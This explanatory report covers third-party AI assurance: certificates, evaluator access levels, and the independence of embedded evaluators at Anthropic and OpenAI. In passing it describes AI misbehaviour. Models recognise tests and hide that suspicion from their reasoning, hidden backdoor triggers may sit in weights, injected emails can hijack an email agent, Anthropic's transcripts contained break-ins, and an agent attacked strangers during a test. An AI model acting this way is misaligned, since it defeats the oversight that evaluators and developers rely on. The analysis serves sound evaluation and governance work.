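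### Registers, yearly red teaming and product certificates

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, runs the STAR Registry, where cloud and AI companies publish their security controls. The Alliance has its own criteria for AI, the AI Controls Matrix. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, which cover companies that build applications on a model, tell auditors to look for records of red teaming by independent specialists and to check that outside audits take place at least once a year. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to examine policies, management sign-off and staff training, and to check whether the policies cover retraining and automatic updates.

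The scheme therefore extends to language models and the products built on them, but auditors who follow these guidelines read about attacks rather than carrying them out. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in the registry could also display an AIUC-1 mark for their agents. The mark depends on AIUC's testing, so the registry entry doesn't give a buyer a second opinion. The Alliance is also one of the contributors to AIUC-1.

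HITRUST, an American body that certifies information security, requires red teaming or similar tests before a company puts a new AI model into use, before a major change to the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. The company then takes whatever measures it considers necessary. Like ETSI's rule on testing, the requirement sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

Common Criteria is a much older international scheme for certifying products, mostly conventional hardware and software such as smart cards and network equipment. The developer writes a document called a "security target", identifying the product and version and stating which threats it withstands. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. EUCC, the EU's version, came into use in February 2025.

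Under this format, the email agent's maker would have to replace "ignores hidden instructions" with a claim that a laboratory can test. But the format suits products that stay the same long enough for a detailed evaluation. An online agent changes often, and even a fixed version can respond differently to the same email. The laboratory would also need an agreed method for attacking agents, which the standards bodies have not yet supplied.

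| Scheme | What it examines | Who examines it | How often | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | Every year, with a full audit every three years | A certificate and its scope |
| SOC 2 | Controls over information systems | A licensed accountant | Usually every year | Usually only that a report exists; customers can request it |
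| AIUC-1 | The controls and behaviour of a particular agent | An outside auditor for the controls, AIUC for the attacks | Audit every year, attacks every quarter | A certificate |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Policies and records for AI controls | An outside auditor, for audited entries | At least every year | A registry entry |
| Common Criteria and EUCC | A product version against its security target | A licensed laboratory and a certification body | For each version, with reviews of later changes | The certificate, the security target and a report |

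### Reading the email agent's certificate

Suppose the email agent's maker displays an AIUC-1 certificate on its website, next to the claim that the agent ignores instructions hidden in messages. The wording in this table is invented, but a buyer would need to ask similar questions about a real certificate.

| Line on the certificate | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|
| System: Email Agent 2.1, reading and replying to mail | The version that pays invoices is outside the scope |
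| Standard: AIUC-1, July 2026 release | The buyer can look up the requirements; an agent certified in January met an earlier set |
| Auditor: an AIUC-accredited firm | An outsider reviewed the controls, but AIUC ran the attacks |
| Issued 1 September 2026, valid for 12 months | The agent met the requirements in September; the buyer should ask for later test results |
| Result: conforms | The agent passed, but the buyer doesn't know how many attacks AIUC tried or how many worked |

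The line about the system needs the most care. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which tools and data to include. If the certificate lists only "the agent", without the model version, tools and data, it probably doesn't cover the setup the customer will use.

AIUC tests for prompt injection, which gives the claim about hijacking some support. But a pass shows only that the agent met the requirement on the attacks AIUC tried, not that it "ignores" hidden instructions. Likewise, AIUC tests for jailbreaks, but a pass doesn't establish that an expert who spent seven hours trying would fail to jailbreak the agent.

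The email agent's maker probably buys its model from another company, so the audit behind the agent's certificate doesn't show whether a thief could copy the model's weights or whether the model's developer can contain a model during testing. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the agent's maker wouldn't show either.

Companies can also overstate what their certification shows. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, announced that its AIUC-1 certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely". But two months later, AIUC, the certifier, wrote in a submission to the Financial Stability Board that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety.

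### Whether certification is premature

In 2024 UK AISI described the science as "too nascent" for evaluations to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It said testers can't easily tell whether they have found the most a model can do. Others may later find better prompts or build better software around the model. The institute therefore wanted systems tested again after important outside developments, as well as after changes to the systems themselves.

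The problem remains, and it has grown with the institute's later findings on models that appear to recognize when they are being tested. The institute still publishes findings and voluntary guidance and leaves certification to others.

Supporters of certification reply that buyers and insurers have to decide now. A bank choosing between two email agents can't wait ten years for a mature science of evaluation, and without a certificate it may rely on the sellers' own claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that a lack of insurance can hold back an entire industry. It gives the example of oil tankers, which can't dock at nearly any major terminal without liability cover. When insurers stopped covering tankers carrying Iranian oil, Iran's oil exports plummeted.

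An insurer can also price a policy without proof that an agent is safe. It needs only a rough estimate of how likely a loss is and how much it would cost, and it can charge more when it is unsure. An imperfect test helps if agents that do badly on it also cause more losses. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would stake their own capital on their judgements of risk.

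Part of this disagreement is about what "certification" means. UK AISI was rejecting the certification of systems as safe. AIUC and ISO/IEC use the word to mean a statement that something meets specified criteria, and evaluators can already support some such statements. For example, a laboratory could certify that a named version of the email agent resisted 9,950 of 10,000 attacks of a stated type in September. This certificate would help a buyer if it included the numbers and the buyer understood that new attacks might succeed more often.

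The stronger objection is that many buyers and insurers may rely on the same test. AIUC itself warns that concentration in a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". If one insurer covers 1,000 companies whose agents all passed the same scenarios, an attack that those scenarios missed could hit many of them in the same week. Insurers can absorb scattered losses much more easily than simultaneous ones. Certificates are useful now, but buyers would be safer with several competing tests and published results than with a single widely trusted certificate.

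### Britain's plan for checking the assessors

Customers also need a way to tell competent assessors from incompetent ones. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took up this problem in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption fall. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a similar figure for 2030.

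The government weighed three ways to assure quality, which ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) summarises for accountants:

- Professional certification or registration would apply to individual assessors. It would give them a recognised qualification, but somebody would first have to design the courses and keep them up to date.
- Process certification would apply to a particular service, such as testing a model's performance. It could quickly make assessors' work more consistent, but similar schemes in cybersecurity had proved slow and expensive, which is hardest on small firms.
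- Accreditation would apply to whole organisations. UKAS would check their competence and impartiality, but there were still few technical standards for it to check them against.

BABL AI's *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation to Build Trusted AI Assurance* reports that the government's roadmap treated professionalising the people who do AI assurance as the most promising near-term step and left the other two steps for later. The government still thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), published two months earlier, had also examined how to turn AI assurance into a profession.

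This order is understandable because a training course is easier to set up than a technical standard. But assessors also need a sound test, since even a certified professional will get a misleading result from running a weak set of hijacking attacks on the email agent.

The UK government committed to creating a framework of skills, a fund for new assurance methods, and a consortium to work towards the new profession. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, the consortium would spend its first year on foundations such as a code of ethics and the skills framework. The £11 million fund was to open for applications in spring 2026.

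The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, and the official website now labels the document as the previous administration's work. Accreditation has advanced for organizations that certify AI management systems. For example, UKAS has accredited BSI. But in 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still proposing accreditation for firms that test models.

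## The access outside evaluators need and get

Even a competent assessor can check only what the developer lets it see. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and products that anyone can use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers that give assessors more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

### What each kind of access is for

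The table pairs each kind of access with a claim that an outsider can't properly check without it.

| What the developer grants | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | The chatbot that customers use today refuses to help with cyberattacks |
| A version without safeguards | The model is too weak to help much with a serious attack, even if someone gets past its filters |
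| Visible reasoning | The agent rejected planted emails because it recognised them as hostile, and not because it suspected a test |
| Fine-tuning (further training of the model) | Customers who train the model on their own data can't remove its refusals |
| Weights and other internals | The model has no hidden trigger that makes it obey one particular attacker |
| Internal documents | The company published the results of every security test it ran |
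| Staff interviews | Employees follow the rules on copying the weights even when they are in a hurry |
| Time | The safeguards withstand several weeks of expert attack |

With access, evaluators can check these claims but may not be able to settle them. Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was in a test rarely appeared in its written reasoning, so an evaluator who read that reasoning would usually have missed it. Even with access to a large model's weights, nobody can reliably find every hidden trigger in them.

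The maker of the email agent can't grant all of this access, because it probably rents its model from another company. It can show an evaluator its own filters, tools and logs. Only the model's developer can provide the weights or a version trained without refusals, so a thorough test may need both companies' consent.

Some kinds of access greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. A language model writes one token at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Evaluators who can see these probabilities, usually as logarithms called log-probabilities, can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular reply. Suppose a hostile email has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an agent write the command that changes a supplier's bank details. A tester who sees only the replies would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the command at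 least once. With log-probabilities, the tester can give the model the email and the command together and calculate the chance in a single run. This works only if the tester knows the command's exact wording, and it is less precise for an agent that reasons before it acts, because the command's probability varies with the reasoning.

### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. The Code says this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but it doesn't explain what any of these involves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels and matches each to one of the Code's terms.

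| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of internals, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

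Black-box access can include more than the public product. Charnock and colleagues count access to a version without refusals or filters as black-box, because the evaluator still sees only outputs. They sometimes include the model's written reasoning too. An evaluator at AL1 could therefore measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, but would have little information about how the developer trained or tested it.

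The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. The match would let a developer call black-box access and minimal information "best practice", which makes that access sound better than it is. But they suggest AL1 only for small updates and low-risk models, so by their criteria most new flagship models would need AL2 or AL3.

Time is a separate part of their scheme. Evaluators' time with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but UK AISI's full red teaming can take several weeks. More time can also help the developer, because an evaluator who can repeat a test and fix its bugs is less likely to report a dangerous ability that the model lacks.

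A single scale of access fits some security claims poorly. To check who can copy a model's weights, an auditor needs comprehensive information about the company but may never send the model a query. A jailbreak tester may need to query the model extensively but know little about the company. A contract would be clearer if it specified access to the model, information and time separately.

Authors also define "white-box access" differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence and security institute RUSI (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), includes training data and development documents in the term. Charnock and colleagues treat those as information about the model. Two companies could therefore both promise "white-box access" and provide quite different things.

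### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence a reader can have in an auditor's conclusion, whereas access levels describe what the developer gives the auditor.

| Level | What it requires | How much confidence it gives | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Some, mainly about a particular system | Yes |
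| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at company-wide risks | More, including about the company itself | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across systems, organisation and risks | High | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect a company that sets out to mislead the auditor | Enough to rule out significant deception | Not yet |

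Suppose a developer claims that only 20 employees can copy its model's weights. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's list of those employees and check it against other documents. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the list with the access logs and interview some of the staff. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had faked the logs or hidden a second copy of the weights on another server.

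Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. It describes the best current practice, so developers can already achieve it. They want the few most advanced developers, whose systems create the largest risks, to reach AAL-2 soon. That level requires those companies to open more of their records and let evaluators scrutinise them as organisations, but it doesn't require new inventions. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on inventions that don't exist yet, so the paper calls for research and pilot projects on them.

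This order is sensible, but an auditor at AAL-1, the lowest level, relies heavily on the company's own information, so the audit is weakest against a company that is selective about what it shares. It is useful for a buyer to know that an outsider found the company's account credible, but a dishonest company might also pass.

An audit at any level can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. Auditors need continuing access to detect this, because an auditor whose access ended with the audit would not notice if the company later changed a filter.

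### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. The most serious is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and an evaluator with direct access to the weights gives thieves one more place to attack.

Trade secrets can leak in less obvious ways. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

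Some findings are dangerous in themselves, because a tester who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get past them. A dishonest tester could also use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues also list reputational damage from worrying results as a risk to the company. That explains why a developer might hesitate, but the public has no reason to accept it as grounds for refusal.

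Outside evaluations also take up staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, often in the weeks before a release, when those employees are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee as a liaison and using standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every contract from scratch.

Hurel and colleagues examine the security risks in more detail. They drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers, and Google supported the project. They identify seven risks:

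- model theft
- capability reconstruction, or rebuilding a model's abilities without taking its files
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other ways round the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, such as a stolen password
- access persistence, when an evaluator's access outlasts the job

They then rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to access to the computers the model runs on. The ratings are "indicative" and come from workshops and expert review rather than a count of incidents, and they acknowledge a gap between the risks on public record and those that might exist. But the matrix lets developers and evaluators argue about a particular risk from a particular type of access. A developer that refuses to show an evaluator a model's reasoning would have to explain which of the seven risks showing it would create.

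The paper proposes technical, procedural and contractual measures and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The measures follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it when the work ends. For example, a laboratory testing the email agent might get an account that shows the model's reasoning but doesn't allow downloads and expires after six weeks. A criminal who stole the password could do only limited damage, and only until the account expired.

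Charnock and colleagues list similar measures from other industries. Evaluators can work through an interface that lets them analyse a model's internals without touching the weights, while the system records everything they do. They can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room at the company, under a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This could work for training costs, for example, but it would be a poor choice for an audit of whether that same AI deceives people.

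Cryptography might eventually allow deeper checks. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run an agreed analysis on secret data and release only the result. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. Charnock and colleagues report that these tools are still too inefficient for very large computations and too awkward for routine use.

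They conclude that safeguards can probably handle the risks, and add that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. The argument from volunteering is weak because companies have volunteered mostly for shallow assessments, which doesn't show that deeper ones would also be worthwhile for them. The conclusion about safeguards is more convincing, because banks and drug companies already let inspectors read their secrets under similar rules. Developers have their strongest case for refusing to hand over a copy of the weights, and a much weaker one for refusing to let an auditor read a test report in a locked room.

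### Researchers who test without permission

Many researchers have no contract with the developer and test the public product. They can access it easily, but developers' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, which is what a jailbreak test does. A developer that notices the test can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

Outside evaluators may also worry about criminal prosecution. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also concerns flaws in computer security, and it is unclear whether getting a chatbot to explain how to make a poison counts as finding one.

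A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people who follow certain rules. In 2024 a group led by the researcher Shayne Longpre asked AI developers for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect it from account suspensions. Researchers need both because a developer can end a study by closing an account, without going to court.

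Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create "targeted" safe harbours for auditors as well as researchers. Protection would depend on following established best practices, and it must not leave a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for harm that a test causes. In July 2026, an agent attacked strangers during a good-faith test at UK AISI. A law that excused every good-faith test would leave people like them without a remedy.

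The condition about best practices is harder to apply because AI testing has few settled practices. Whoever sets them would decide which researchers get protection. A long list of requirements might exclude a lone hacker who finds a serious jailbreak, though a university laboratory could probably meet it.

Developers can also object that a criminal and a researcher look identical in the logs, and that criminals would claim to be researchers. Registering researchers before they test would solve much of this problem but would also warn the developer. It would also change what the test measures, because closing suspicious accounts is part of a developer's defence. A researcher whose account the developer has agreed not to close is attacking a weaker system than a criminal would face, and should disclose this in the report.

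Even a generous safe harbour would allow only the access listed in the first row of the table. It would protect someone who jailbreaks the public chatbot, but it wouldn't give them the model's reasoning or the company's test records.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for the first review. In a later review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of another report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

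The October 2026 review covers the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. The safeguards include automated reviews of what models do inside the company, sandboxes, and checks on the code that models write.

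Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the internal version of Anthropic's report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since showing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But without them, even a careful reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

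The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

These judgements are compatible. A bank with a broken alarm can be right that nobody emptied its vault last year, because no burglar in town could open it, but the bank should worry when better burglars arrive. Likewise, METR's agreement applies to the models of July 2026 and gives little assurance about more capable ones, for which the monitoring would matter more.

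Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. Because the reviewers worked only from a document Anthropic had written, they could find weak arguments and awkward evidence in it but couldn't search for problems the company had missed.

Preparing raw records for an outside evaluator can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed, as happened at Anthropic the same summer. The July scan in which Anthropic found its first three break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, and Anthropic found a fourth break-in there. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious.

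### Evaluators inside the company

By October, METR had access to much more than one document. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

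The team first studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff did the work of two and a half full-time people for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. That is about 28 weeks of work for one person, while outside testers often get a few days before a release.

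In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

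This affected METR's conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In an earlier project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR deep access to assess the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR (2026) told its supporters in a progress report that this access let it set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR has an interest in saying so, but the August report gives independent grounds to believe it.

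METR was still uncertain even with deep access. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the private evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

Many of the details that matter can't safely be made public and take an expert to interpret, so Brundage and colleagues see confidential access for someone the public trusts as the answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this is premature. An auditor can verify a claim when there is an agreed way to test it, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop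 if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

Each argument is right about a different kind of claim. Auditors have decades of practice checking who can copy a secret file, so a customer can reasonably accept a confidential inspection of weight security if its conclusion is published. For claims about misalignment, other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether the evaluator interpreted it correctly. They could only partly do this for METR's study of Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up Anthropic's competitors.

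## Who chooses and pays the evaluator, and who decides what is published

An evaluator can have extensive access to a company and still depend on it. METR's staff had desks and equipment inside Anthropic, but Anthropic decided which of their evidence the public could read.

"Independent" is too broad a word to describe arrangements between evaluators and developers. One laboratory might refuse a developer's money but let the developer choose its questions, while another might take the money and publish whatever it finds. A buyer can learn more by asking separately who pays, who chooses the questions and who decides what is published, because contracts or published policies contain evidence of most of these.

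In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models from inside the company. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table applies six questions to those terms.

| Part of independence | What to ask | Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI |
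|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who picked the evaluator and its staff? | OpenAI picked Transluce and must approve each embedded employee |
| Payment | Who pays, and for what? | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Other business | What else does the evaluator sell to the company, or hope to do for it? | The two sides intend a larger assessment in early 2027 |
| Scope | Who decides what the evaluator examines? | OpenAI rules on requests for more access; Transluce will publish the requests and the answers |
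| Publication | Who can cut or block the report? | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Bad news | Who hears it, and what happens next? | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings |

Transluce does well on payment but less well on selection and scope. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair reasons to reject someone, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had used that power to keep out a critic.

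### Payment and the next contract

OpenAI described its general terms for outside testers a year earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers to compensate all of them with money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. The compensation never depends on the result.

That rule removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but a laboratory may still want the next contract. Suppose a laboratory earns $200,000 per test and does four tests a year for one developer. If a harsh report lowers its chance of getting next year's work from 90% to 60%, the report costs it an expected $240,000, which is more than it earned for the test. The laboratory therefore has a reason to soften the report even if the developer makes no threats.

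METR is funded mainly by donations, so it doesn't depend on fees from the developers it evaluates. It says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A developer could still punish METR by withdrawing access, and Transluce is in a similar position because it hopes for broader access next year.

An evaluator that refuses developers' money has to find other funders, who may have views of their own. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of its members fear an AI catastrophe, and donors with that fear might prefer evaluators who find danger. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes the opposite complaint, that evaluation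 became the flagship project of people worried about extinction and ended up helping the AI companies.

METR's October review of Anthropic, which accepted the company's conclusion but criticised its argument, doesn't fit either complaint well.

In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a non-profit could supply, and it introduced new governance rules to protect its mission. A for-profit company can raise money from investors to hire more evaluators. But investors will expect it to win customers, and frontier developers are among the most obvious ones.

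### Evaluators that also sell defences

Apollo Research set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Its evaluators at OpenAI will examine whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A report that developers' own monitoring misses a great deal would help Apollo sell its monitoring product, while a favorable report might help it win OpenAI as a customer. These incentives conflict, but they don't necessarily cancel out. Having a separate product team helps most if the people who write the report earn nothing from the product.

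Many commercial red-teaming firms have the same conflict. Gray Swan, for example, runs attack competitions and a public tracker, and also sells protection against attacks. Selling defences has some advantages for a tester, because the firm can see which attacks criminals actually use against its customers.

The risk of a misleading result is greatest when a firm measures how much its own product improves security. Suppose a firm hijacks an email agent in 8% of attempts, sells the agent's maker a filter, and then reports a rate of 0.5%. Both measurements could be accurate, but the firm knows which attacks its filter stops and may have chosen similar ones for the second test. The maker should have a different laboratory do the retest, using attacks that the filter's seller has not seen.

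Goodfire's role at OpenAI is further from an independent assessment. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

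The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain a separate company. However, a company has an unusually strong interest in keeping the goodwill of a client that might one day buy it. If OpenAI directs the work, it is a first-party check, and buyers shouldn't give it as much weight as an outside check.

### Who sets the scope

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November pilot was much narrower, and researchers criticised it in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

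Even Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx argued that employees are valuable because they tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

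The rule on employees seems too strict. OpenAI has good reason to stop staff from handing over trade secrets casually, but an employee who wants to report a skipped safety test is unlikely to do so if the company has to join the conversation.

OpenAI plans to give METR more freedom, but only on a single training run, the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI has done so far. METR would set its own priorities and design its own experiments, so it could look for failures in that run that OpenAI's tests missed. It could not look for problems in other runs. The choice of run is at least defensible, because OpenAI didn't pick it for having unusually few problems.

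A narrow scope can also prevent an evaluator from reaching a conclusion. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them. Readers could easily mistake an inconclusive report for a finding that nothing was wrong, so Apollo and Transluce were right to insist on being free to explain publicly the conditions they worked under. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency".

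A developer can also influence a test by watching it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator lacks privacy. A developer that reads a tester's prompts learns which weaknesses the tester is looking for, and could block those attacks before the test ends. OpenAI's 2025 terms allow for "zero-data retention where needed", under which the company doesn't keep the prompts and answers. This protects outside testers but is less help to embedded staff, who do much of their work on the company's devices.

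### Who can block publication

OpenAI says it reviews and approves outsiders' publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Under the contract excerpts it has published, testers may publish non-commercial research only if it reveals nothing confidential and OpenAI approves it in writing. The excerpts don't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing, so it could refuse for other reasons.

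The definition of confidential information is also broad. It includes the outputs of any model or model version that isn't publicly available on the date the tester wants to publish. It also includes the tester's own work with that model, and even the terms of the contract.

Under these terms, if a laboratory finds a flaw so serious that the developer never releases the model, the findings stay confidential. The worst results are therefore the least likely to reach the public, and a customer who reads only the published reports will get too favourable a picture of how models do in testing. OpenAI has let METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular publish reports after review, but readers can't know how many reports it has refused or how much testers left out to get approval.

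The terms of Apollo's pilot, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

Apollo faces a tighter rule on information from OpenAI employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, and Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. But an evaluator with narrow access will often be unable to establish the facts another way, so limiting its access also limits what it can publish.

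In a project with four developers, METR controlled the conclusions of the public report, but the companies controlled many of the facts it could include. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gave each company a private report and wrote the public report itself, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

Developers also want time to act before an evaluator publishes problems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A delay is sensible for a working jailbreak, which criminals could copy, but it makes little sense for a finding that the company skipped a required test, since attackers can't use that information. A fair contract would treat the two differently and set a date after which the evaluator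 can publish even if the developer has fixed nothing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, a month before the pilot, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

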